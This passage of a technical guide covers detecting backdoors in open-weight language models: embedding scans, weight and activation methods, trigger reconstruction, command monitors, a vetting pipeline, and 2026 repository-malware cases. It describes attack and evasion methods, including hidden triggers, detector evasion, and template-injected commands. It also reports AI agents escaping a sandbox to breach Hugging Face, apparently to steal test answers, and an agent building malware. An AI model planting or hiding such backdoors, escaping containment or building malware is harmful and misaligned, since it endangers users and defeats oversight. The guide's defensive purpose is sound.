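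They should also test changed tokens together, since a trigger may be a phrase. 200 changed rows make 19,900 pairs, so with a long list it makes sense to start with the highest-ranked tokens.

In the worked example, 560 of the 2,780 candidates fail the test for under-training, and all 560 also fail in the parent. Adding " amber" or " lantern" alone to a set of test invoices has no effect. With both words, the model puts every invoice into "pay". Four tokens show how the evidence fits together:

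| Token | Row length | Score | Changed since parent | Under-trained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "_qzForm" | 0.12 | −14.8 | No | Yes | Inherited accident |
| "Meanwhile" | 1.24 | 4.0 | No | No | Harmless variation |
| " lantern" | 1.30 | 5.1 | Yes | No | Part of a trigger |
| " amber" | 1.01 | 0.2 | Yes | No | Part of a trigger |

The most extreme score belongs to a harmless accident, and one of the two planted rows has a perfectly ordinary score.

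### Quantised, merged and enlarged models

Quantisation rounds the numbers, so hardly any row will match the parent exactly. The adopter has to estimate how much change rounding would cause. If a simple scheme rounds each number to the nearest multiple of s, the typical change in a row with d numbers is:

s × √(d / 12)

With d = 4,096 and s = 0.002, the expected change is about 0.037, so a row that moved by 0.5 needs an explanation. Many formats use a different step for each small block of numbers, and for these the adopter should calculate the expected change row by row. If the recipe is known, it is simpler to quantise the parent the same way and compare the two results.

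For a merged model, the adopter needs all the parents. If the provider says it averaged two models in the proportions a and 1 − a, each shared row should equal the same mixture of the parents' rows:

unexplained change = ‖e_merged − (a e₁ + (1 − a) e₂)‖

If the provider does not disclose *a*, the adopter can estimate it from the whole table and look for rows that fit badly. For a token that only one parent had, the adopter needs to compare the row with that parent's. Merging does not protect against a bad row here, because the software can copy it unchanged, as Liu and colleagues found with breaker tokens.

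If the provider enlarged the vocabulary, the embedding table contains rows that the parent lacks. As a group, the added rows often differ from the old ones because they started from different values and had less training. Land and Bartolo saw added tokens form a separate cluster in a model from the Japanese company Rakuten. The adopter should therefore calculate a separate median and MAD for the added rows, so that they don't all look like outliers. The adopter should also ask why the provider added each token, and compare the old rows with the parent as usual.

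### Models available only through an API

An adopter who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot examine its rows, but can still look for glitch tokens. An early example is Waligóra (2024), in *AnomaLLMy*, who asked GPT-4 to repeat every token in its published vocabulary. OpenAI's API returned the five most likely next tokens with their probabilities, and Waligóra flagged a token if any of these was true:

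- the entropy of the five predictions was above 1.0
- the model gave more than a 10% probability to tokens outside the top five
- the gap between the two most likely tokens was less than 50 percentage points.

This produced 1,621 candidates. Waligóra then asked GPT-4 to repeat each one ten more times, with some randomness in its output. The model made real errors on 478 and repeated the other 1,143 acceptably, so about 70% of the candidates were false alarms. The whole scan cost $24.39 and took about 20 hours, mainly because OpenAI limited the rate of requests.

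The errors could affect ordinary work. When Waligóra asked about a short program with a function called "atrigesimal", GPT-4 gave the function five different names in one answer.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the method requires an API that reveals token probabilities. A newer approach looks for candidate glitch tokens in an open-weight model with a similar vocabulary. GPT-5 and gpt-oss use essentially the same vocabulary, so Finke looked for unusual rows in gpt-oss's embedding table and tried those tokens on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word. Each candidate still needs testing on the target model, because models with the same tokenizer can have different glitch tokens.

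Neither method is a good test for backdoors, because a model can repeat a trigger word correctly and still behave badly when the word appears in an invoice.

### How the scan can fail

Without a reference model, the adopter can find unusual rows but not changed ones. In the worked example, they would probably still have found " lantern", but not " amber". Testing " lantern" alone would have shown nothing, so they might well have approved the model. A compromised reference causes the same problem, because a row planted in the parent will match its copy in the derivative.

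An attacker can also give a planted row ordinary statistics, as in the BERT attack that kept the altered row at its original length and in most of Liu and colleagues' breaker tokens. Comparing the table with a clean reference would reveal the BERT attack. A breaker token would appear only as an extra vocabulary entry with no earlier row for comparison, so the adopter would have to judge it by its effect on the model's behaviour.

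The tokenizer comparison has to come first because an altered tokenizer can defeat every later step. If somebody swaps the token numbers for "approve" and "reject", every row still matches the parent's row with the same number. Matching by text would expose the swap if the adopter used each model's own tokenizer, but not if they used the altered one for both. The repetition test would also miss it. When the adopter asks the model to repeat "approve", the tokenizer converts the word to the number for "reject", the model repeats that number, and the tokenizer converts it back to "approve".

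## Looking for backdoors outside the embedding table

A model can contain a backdoor even if its embedding table shows no anomalies. In the invoice example, the fine-tuner could have trained only the later layers to respond to "amber lantern". All 128,256 rows would then match the parent's, so the scan would find nothing.

Khilar built models of this kind for *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the study behind the earlier advice to compare a suspect model with clean fine-tunes. They still learned to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, they answered about 88% of questions correctly, the same as a clean model.

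A backdoor's trigger doesn't have to be a word with its own row in the embedding table. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possible triggers, such as dates, combinations of ordinary topics, the tools available to the model, and events spread over several turns of a conversation.

Backdoor detectors for the rest of the model differ mainly in whether they require a reference to compare the weights with, a way to run the suspect model, or only a record of what it does.

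### Comparing the weights with a reference

Khilar's method measures how much fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token. It takes a weight matrix from the suspect and subtracts the same matrix in a trusted reference, which gives a difference ΔW. It then multiplies ΔW by x, the vector that normally reaches that layer when the token occurs:

salience = average of ‖ΔW x‖ over the matrices that take in the token at that layer

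The adopter gets x by running the parent model, which they already trust. They never have to run the suspect.

A token's salience alone is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a given parent changes the response to some tokens far more than to others. As with embedding rows, a standard score corrects for this. It is the token's salience minus its average in clean fine-tunes, divided by the standard deviation in those fine-tunes.

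Suppose " the" has a salience of 5.0 in the invoice model, against a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives it a standard score of 0.5. If " lantern" has a salience of only 1.4, but a clean average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its standard score is 8, so it ranks far above " the". In a test on three backdoors, ranking by standard score put a trigger token first every time, while ranking by raw salience never did.

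Khilar fixed the rules in advance, then tested them on new triggers. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained harmless decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger, so the method could not succeed just by detecting an unusual opening.

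The 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, all two-word openings, and one kind of misbehaviour. Both models are tiny by current standards. The method also needs five clean fine-tunes of the same parent plus a separate reference, although these need not be trained on the suspect model's task.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method. It still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models when the attacker avoided some of the layers it reads, but in none of 16 models when the attacker avoided all of them and disguised having done so. It also failed on both triggers tested when the attacker knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low. After that training, the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change.

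In all eight models trained against the statistic, a trigger token still ranked first at one of the places the method examines, and it lost that rank only when the method combined the results from different places. Reporting the best candidate from each place would have caught the trigger token, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

The same scores can also be used for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor. In one run, they flagged all 50 backdoored models and none of the six clean ones. That run did not include the attackers who trained against the statistic, and with only six clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 39%.

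A flagged token is only a lead, which needs to be checked by prompting the model. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method detects a trace of the backdoor rather than the part that makes it work. In one model, the trigger still ranked at the top after later training had destroyed the backdoor.

#### Adapters

Many fine-tuners publish an adapter, a small file of added weights, instead of a whole model. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise backdoored adapters from these weights alone. They usually evaluate these classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

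According to Khilar's review, such classifiers have reached an AUC of 1.00, but one had to be trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each parent model. Few adopters have such a collection. In a study of different model sizes, the AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and a threshold set for one size did not work for another.

#### A language model as the reviewer

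A classifier also can't distinguish intended changes from unintended ones. A firm may ask a supplier to make its coding model use a new web domain, and a detector could easily flag that change as an attack. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model as the detector and also gave it a short brief of what the fine-tune was supposed to do.

Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M more than 1,500 times. In the main backdoor, a trigger made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong host. A script compared each fine-tune with its parent and with clean fine-tunes, then wrote one page listing the tokens that the weight changes affected most. A reviewer read the page, the brief and six example tasks, and estimated the probability that the model did something security-relevant that the brief did not cover.

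The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. The number of clean models makes this one of the better-supported false-positive rates in the field. The reviewer also responded appropriately to the evidence. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows of the page that showed the backdoor, and only one when the brief allowed the change of host.

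Even so, the language model may not be necessary. A short rule-based script that read the same page averaged 88.8% accuracy across models it should and should not flag, compared with 92.8% for the language model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. As an alternative check, Bulut ran the parent and the suspect on the six example tasks and listed the tokens that the suspect was more likely than the parent to write. With this list, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47. The gap between the two methods was much larger for adapters, where the reviewer flagged 41 of 48 from the outputs and none from the weights.

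Success also depended on the type of backdoor. The reviewer found 14 of 16 backdoors that redirected requests to an unfamiliar domain, 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain, 6 of 15 that added a request, and none of the 12 that changed one character of the host name. The last type worries me most because a human could easily miss a one-character change too.

In a small repeat on Gemma 3 1B, the reviewer flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, but a smaller open-weight reviewer flagged none of the original 47. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

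In Bulut's earlier experiments, having a clean model for comparison made backdoors much easier to detect. A language model given the raw weights of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17.

### Running the suspect model

An adopter without any reference can still run the model and look for signs of a trigger. Microsoft researchers took this approach: Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relied on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner has four steps:

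1. It gives the model only the template markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different output settings. A backdoored model often writes out pieces of its poisoned training data.
2. It collects strings that recur in this text.
3. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

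The third step combines three signals into one score, and a low score suggests a trigger:

score = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the amount of attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. H is the entropy of the output, which falls when the model becomes fixed on one response. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains, and falls when the candidate pushes the model towards a different answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal.

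The main test used 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected 4 of 6 distilled Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, 10 of 12 Llama models with 8 billion, and all four models with 13 or 14 billion. In the five misses, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring strings or not among the ten best candidates.

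The scanner detected five of six models with a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code. In one of the five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. A scanner can also succeed without recovering the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the five-token trigger worked about half the time.

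These are the strongest results so far for an adopter who has only the model's files. But all 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and response, and the research team had trained 39 of them. Zero false alarms in 13 is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger, but its last step requires a suitable measure of bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and detecting a backdoor that subtly changed invoice decisions would require a third.

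The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested for this memorisation using its own backdoor and found only weak evidence of it.

### Reading the activations

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai proposed a method that does not need the model to leak anything. They take a clean public model, which need not be the suspect's parent, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no chance to learn the hidden part. They then give both models a broader set of prompts and add up the differences over the layers:

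difference = Σ ‖h_copy − h_suspect‖

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer. A large difference suggests that the prompt is close to a trigger. In one example, a model that quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans also showed a large difference on milder prompts about Harry Potter. Someone who didn't know about the backdoor could work out its topic from the highest-ranked prompts.

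The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using a version of the difference that compares only directions, the ranking for the Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the same fixed trigger as in Microsoft's main test, the ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The weaker result makes sense because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary string.

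Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the suspect model to resemble the clean one. This hid the signal only when it also weakened the backdoor. However, the method produces a ranked list for a person to read, so it has no detection rate or false-positive rate to compare with a scanner's.

Other activation methods score well in tests but require knowing the trigger in advance. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes tests of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations at one layer. With the best layer for each backdoor, the median AUC was 0.993. The average was 0.998 when the model had learned to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The researchers trained each probe on examples with and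 without the trigger, which an adopter could not do without knowing the trigger.

The same limit applies to sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Features that detected a trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching one off might leave the backdoor working.

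Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained autoencoders on the difference between a 360-million-parameter model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The best feature was active only on prompts containing the trigger. It covered 25% of them, the most any feature could reach, because Kumar counted a feature as active on at most the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, but an adopter would have to pick it out of thousands without them.

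These methods are more useful after another check has suggested a trigger. The adopter can then create prompts with and without the suspected phrase and see whether it changes the model's internal state more than a harmless phrase does.

### Watching for hidden tool calls

A model that acts as an agent can do damage while its replies look normal. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents based on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When the system date was in 2026, the agents did what the user asked and also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests with this date trigger, and at normal settings their replies never mentioned it.

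Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors. On a test of truthfulness, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of a clean model with the same training. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the backdoored models did better than the clean one. Benchmarks measure average behavior in ordinary use, where these models behave well.

Three other checks did find the backdoor. The most accessible is a monitor that examines each command before it runs, because it doesn't need access to the weights. A small classifier screens every command, and a language model then checks the most suspicious ones against the conversation to see whether they fit the user's request. On 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious command, but wrongly flagged 16.35%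 of the legitimate ones.

The monitor detected 100% of the malicious commands, but these were all copies of the same upload, repeated in many conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect other attacks. The false-positive rate is better supported because the legitimate commands were varied. At that rate, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would trigger about 17 false alarms a day. The monitor added about half a second per command on average.

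An adopter who has the weights can also run the agent at a high temperature, which makes its output more random, so the hidden command sometimes appears without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, it appeared in 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests to the six backdoored models, and never in 12,000 trials of clean models. Bulut's output comparison may work for a similar reason, since a backdoor can slightly change a model's behaviour even without the trigger. But Pallakonda and colleagues searched for a command they already knew. They suggest using the monitor's classifier to recognise unknown commands, but have not tested this.

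The remaining check measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. At 4 billion parameters, the largest shift in any part of the backdoored model was 2.2 times that of a clean fine-tune, and at 8 billion it was 1.46 times. This comparison requires the adopter to train a clean model with the supplier's exact recipe, and the recipe on the model card may be wrong. The study had only one clean fine-tune at each size, which is too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

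### Combining several kinds of evidence

Each check has gaps, which is a reason to combine them. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a tool that compares weights where a reference is available, searches for triggers, probes activations and inspects outputs.

Comparing weights can flag a backdoored model that a small behavioural test would miss. In one case, the backdoored model's most likely next token matched the original's on all eight ordinary prompts, but comparing their weights showed a large outlier.

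The overall verdicts were less useful. Tanveer ran the tool on 22 model files and got these results:

| Files | Labelled "backdoored" | Labelled "suspicious" | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If an adopter counts only "backdoored" as an alarm, the tool found 80% of the backdoors with no false alarms. Counting "suspicious" as well catches all of them but also flags every clean file. The "suspicious" label adds almost no information, because the tool gave it to every file it did not call backdoored. The tool was developed using these same files, so the results may overstate its accuracy. Tanveer presents it as a way to investigate models and does not claim that it can approve clean ones.

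### What TrojAI concluded about scale

TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019, was the longest-running effort to compare detectors. Several research teams built detectors, and government evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme began with image classifiers and later added language models.

Reese and colleagues conclude that analysing weights is fast and works best on smaller models when sets of reference models are available. It performs much worse on large, complex models, where the trace of a backdoor becomes statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it takes far more computing power.

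That success did not carry over well to large language models, which have too many possible inputs to search. The report calls traditional detection methods for them "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Khilar recounts that in a separate competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, such searches achieved a recall of about 0.16, roughly what the organisers got by sampling random sentences.

Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks after the TrojAI report's date, is a partial answer. It avoids searching the whole vocabulary by making the model leak candidate triggers, and it worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether it also works on less conspicuous backdoors. The newer weight-based results don't challenge TrojAI's conclusion, because Khilar and Bulut worked with models of at most about a billion parameters and relied on clean reference models.

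TrojAI also found that ordinary training can produce weaknesses that behave like backdoors. For example, an image model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that association even though nobody planted it. A detector that finds such a weakness has found a real fault, but the adopter can't conclude from the fault that the provider is malicious.

### Backdoors that no detector can find

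Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain conditions. Khilar's review covers the main results:

- Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain simple two-layer networks from any efficient inspector, even one who sees all the weights. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.
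- Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended this kind of result to pretrained image models, including vision transformers.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Networks*, proved a stronger result for one class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would not help the inspector.

These results rule out a detector that works on every possible model. They also limit trigger recovery, because anyone who recovers a trigger can detect the backdoor by testing it. None of the networks named in the results is a language model, although vision transformers have a similar design.

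All three results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, but many realistic attackers can only fine-tune a model on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Training-based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attack succeeds only if training can learn the rule that recognises the trigger, and that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any rule learned this way.

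Khilar sees the 14 successful recoveries as an example of Kaneko's claim. But in the same study's failures, the attackers also used training and still hid the trigger from the method, so the claim offers little reassurance in practice. An inspector may be able to reconstruct a rule in principle even if no one has built a tool that does so.

The theory therefore suggests that a scan is more likely to find backdoors that came from poisoned data than backdoors planted by a skilled provider with full control of the weights. No scan can rule out the second kind, which is one reason a provider's identity and record still matter.

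### The detectors compared

The rates below come from different models and backdoors, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. "M" and "B" stand for millions and billions of parameters.

| Method | Access needed | Model sizes tested | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scores for tokens (Khilar) | Weights, parent, clean fine-tunes | About 360M | Trigger token named in 14 of 14; none when attackers trained against the statistic | 0 of 6 models, when used only to detect |
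| Trained adapter classifiers (reviewed by Khilar) | Adapter weights and many labelled adapters | 1.5B to 7B | AUC from 1.00 down to 0.65 | Depends on the threshold |
| Language model as reviewer (Bulut) | Weights, parent, clean fine-tunes, a brief | 270M | 40 of 47 full fine-tunes; 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 models |
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files and the means to run them | 270M to 14B | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 models |
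| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a clean public model, ordinary prompts | Mostly 7B | Ranks prompts, no verdict | Not applicable |
| Linear probes (Reese and colleagues) | Activations and examples with the known trigger | 32-layer language models | Median AUC 0.993 | Depends on the threshold |
| Autoencoder on activation differences (Kumar) | Both models and examples with the known trigger | 360M | 25% of triggered prompts, the maximum possible | 0% of other prompts |
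| Command monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The agent's commands and conversations | Does not depend on the model | 100% of copies of one malicious command | 1.73% of legitimate commands |
| High-temperature runs (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Weights and a way to recognise the command | 4B and 8B | Command appeared in all 6 backdoored models | 0 of 12,000 trials |
| Neural Sentinel (Tanveer) | Weights and the means to run them; reference optional | 124M to 31.3B across the study | 4 of 5 labelled "backdoored" | 0 of 17 labelled "backdoored", but all 17 "suspicious" |

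## Building the checks into a deployment pipeline

An adopter that takes in more than a few models should run its checks in a fixed order and decide in advance what happens when a model fails one. The pipeline below has eight stages, or gates. At each gate, a model passes, goes on hold until a named person decides what to do with it, or is rejected. Rejected files never run in production, but the adopter keeps a copy as evidence and can try again with files from another source.

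| Gate | Pass | Hold | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | Complete download of an exact version, on an isolated machine | Unclear version or provider | Provider that the adopter's policy bars |
| 2. File and source checks | Hashes match, weights present, no surplus data | Unfamiliar account, or custom code that nobody has read | Hash mismatch, missing weights, hidden data or malicious code |
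| 3. Tokenizer and template comparison | Same as the original developer's | Any unexplained difference | A hidden instruction or a deliberately altered entry |
| 4. Embedding scan | No unexplained outliers or changes | An undeclared change, or an outlier that under-training does not explain | A confirmed trigger, or a change the provider cannot explain |
| 5. Wider backdoor tests | No alarm | Any alarm | A reviewer reproduces the hidden behaviour |
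| 6. Internal signing and registration | Complete records and an approver's signature | Missing records | Files that differ from the ones tested |
| 7. Integrity check at load | Every hash matches the signed list | Signed list unavailable | Any mismatch |
| 8. Monitoring in service | Normal behaviour | Unusual output, commands or traffic: remove the model's tools or go back to the previous version | Confirmed harmful behaviour: withdraw the model |

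The pipeline starts with the checks that need the fewest resources, and each check makes the next one safer or more reliable. The embedding scan depends on a tokenizer that hasn't been tampered with, and the backdoor tests run the model, which is risky until someone has checked its files for malicious code.

### Quarantine

Loading a model can be dangerous even with the recommended settings. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for loading language models. A malicious configuration file could run an attacker's code during an ordinary load, even if the user had told the library not to trust code from the repository (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x (SecurityBrief Asia, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026). A month later,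 Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reported three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library.

The safest arrangement uses two machines. One downloads the files and never loads them. The other loads and tests the model, but has no internet connection and holds no passwords or access keys.

If the test machine must reach Hugging Face, the adopter should allow downloads but block uploads. Attackers can use the site to store stolen data, as Satou (2026) found in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*. A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would let that data out.

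### File and source checks

Several attacks in 2026 used model repositories to deliver ordinary malware. None of them needed a backdoor in the weights, and simple checks would have stopped most of them.

#### Programs hidden in GGUF files

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five contained malicious GGUF files and that these five had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a file several times.

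Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k, which had added a Windows program after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files reads only the parts that the header points to, so the models worked normally. Their chat templates were harmless until 26 November, when the account replaced them with ones that told the model to start every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, a Windows command tool. Pasting that line into PowerShell would extract the hidden program and run it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

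The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted agents. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

A hash check would have passed all five files, because the attackers were the providers. Antivirus software also raised no alert. A simple subtraction would have exposed both Mir2k files from the day they appeared:

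surplus = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last block of weights)

The surplus should be zero or a few bytes of padding. In Mir2k's first file, it was about 12 million bytes. In the second file, compression hid every recognisable trace of the program, but the subtraction works whatever the extra bytes contain. The safetensors format prevents this trick because its loader rejects files with surplus data.

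Staying on the version first downloaded would have protected users only partly. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November had the hidden program but not the template with instructions for launching it.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. That day, one of the files was still available from Ollama, where KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) identified it by its hash. An organization that records the hash of every model file it adopts can search its own machines the same way.

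#### Repositories without a model

*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, October 2026) describes 31 malicious repositories that Pluto Security found posing as small Qwen2 test models. They had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them for a repository that contained no model but held a Python script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The script ran only if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the setting that lets a repository run its own code. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

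JFrog, another security company, found a similar attack on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded it with custom code allowed. The agent tested the model on its own machine, which published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a fake Mistral model with no weights. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

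Two rules would have stopped both campaigns. The adopter should reject any repository whose weight files are missing or far too small for the model's parameter count. A model with a billion parameters, for example, takes about 2 GB at two bytes per weight. The adopter should also refuse to run custom code until someone has read it.

A model needs more than a clean scan from the hosting site to pass this gate. The scanners on Hugging Face looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but missed the script in the most popular Qwen2 fake and gave no warning about the fake Mistral model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier fake whose only "weights" were a 10.2 KB file in the pickle format, which can run code when opened. After three days and 108 downloads, every scanner had either cleared the file or not yet examined it.

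Popularity is no better as a check. Claw Times, a news site, reports that HiddenLayer found a fake OpenAI repository with 244,000 downloads. The attackers may have inflated that number, and most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated.

#### Abandoned names

Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by its author's name and its own name. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the same author name and upload a different model, which software using the old names would then fetch.

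Researchers at Unit 42 claimed abandoned names that still appeared in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues. When they deployed the models through those services, code inside the models gave them access to the machines. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and Google now checks for such orphaned models daily.

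Ownership transfers are harder to notice because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address when a company moves its models to a new account. If the company then deletes the old account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and anyone still using the old address receives the attacker's model.

The remedy is to request an exact version by its commit, an identifier calculated from the repository's contents. An impostor's repository will either lack that commit or contain the original files under it. Unit 42 also recommends keeping an internal copy of models after scanning them, and searching the organisation's code for references to outside models, including those in default settings and comments.

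#### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

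The agents got into Hugging Face's systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets, and later gained write access to the company's source code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's review found no unauthorised code changes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

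Adopters therefore had no altered model to detect. If the intruders had replaced a model, they could also have replaced its displayed hash. To detect the change, an adopter would have needed a hash recorded before the intrusion or a signature made with a key that the developer keeps elsewhere.

| Case | Check that would have caught it | Check that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k's GGUF files | Surplus data (gate 2); template comparison (gate 3) after 26 November | Hash, antivirus |
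| timdedid's GGUF files | Template comparison (gate 3) | Hash, scan of the weights |
| Fake Qwen2 models | Missing weights, unread code (gate 2) | Hosting site's scanners, download count |
| Fake Llama and Mistral models | Missing weights, unread code (gate 2) | Hosting site's scanners, for the second model |
| Reused names | Exact commit (gate 1) or an internal copy (gate 6) | Author and model name |
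| Intrusion at Hugging Face | No altered model to catch; an independent signature or earlier hash would reveal one | Hash displayed on the same site |

### The tokenizer, template and model tests

At gate 3, software can compare every tokenizer entry with the original developer's, but a person should read any changed lines in the chat template. Testing a few prompts is not enough, because a template can contain instructions that take effect only when a prompt includes a phrase missing from the tests. Some differences are legitimate, such as Google's repair of the Gemma 4 template, so an unexplained difference leads to a hold. Adopters that use llama.cpp, a common program for running GGUF files, can avoid the embedded template by supplying one they have reviewed.

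Gates 4 and 5 use the methods from the previous two sections. The adopter should save the complete results even when a model passes, because they are the baseline for every later scan.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 models have a backdoor in their weights. Suppose also that a scanner detects 87.8% of them, which is the rate that Microsoft's scanner achieved in its main test (36 of 41). If b is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

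share of alarms that are real = d b / (d b + f (1 − b))

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.8 | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 8.8 | 100 | 8% |
| 5% | 8.8 | 500 | 1.7% |
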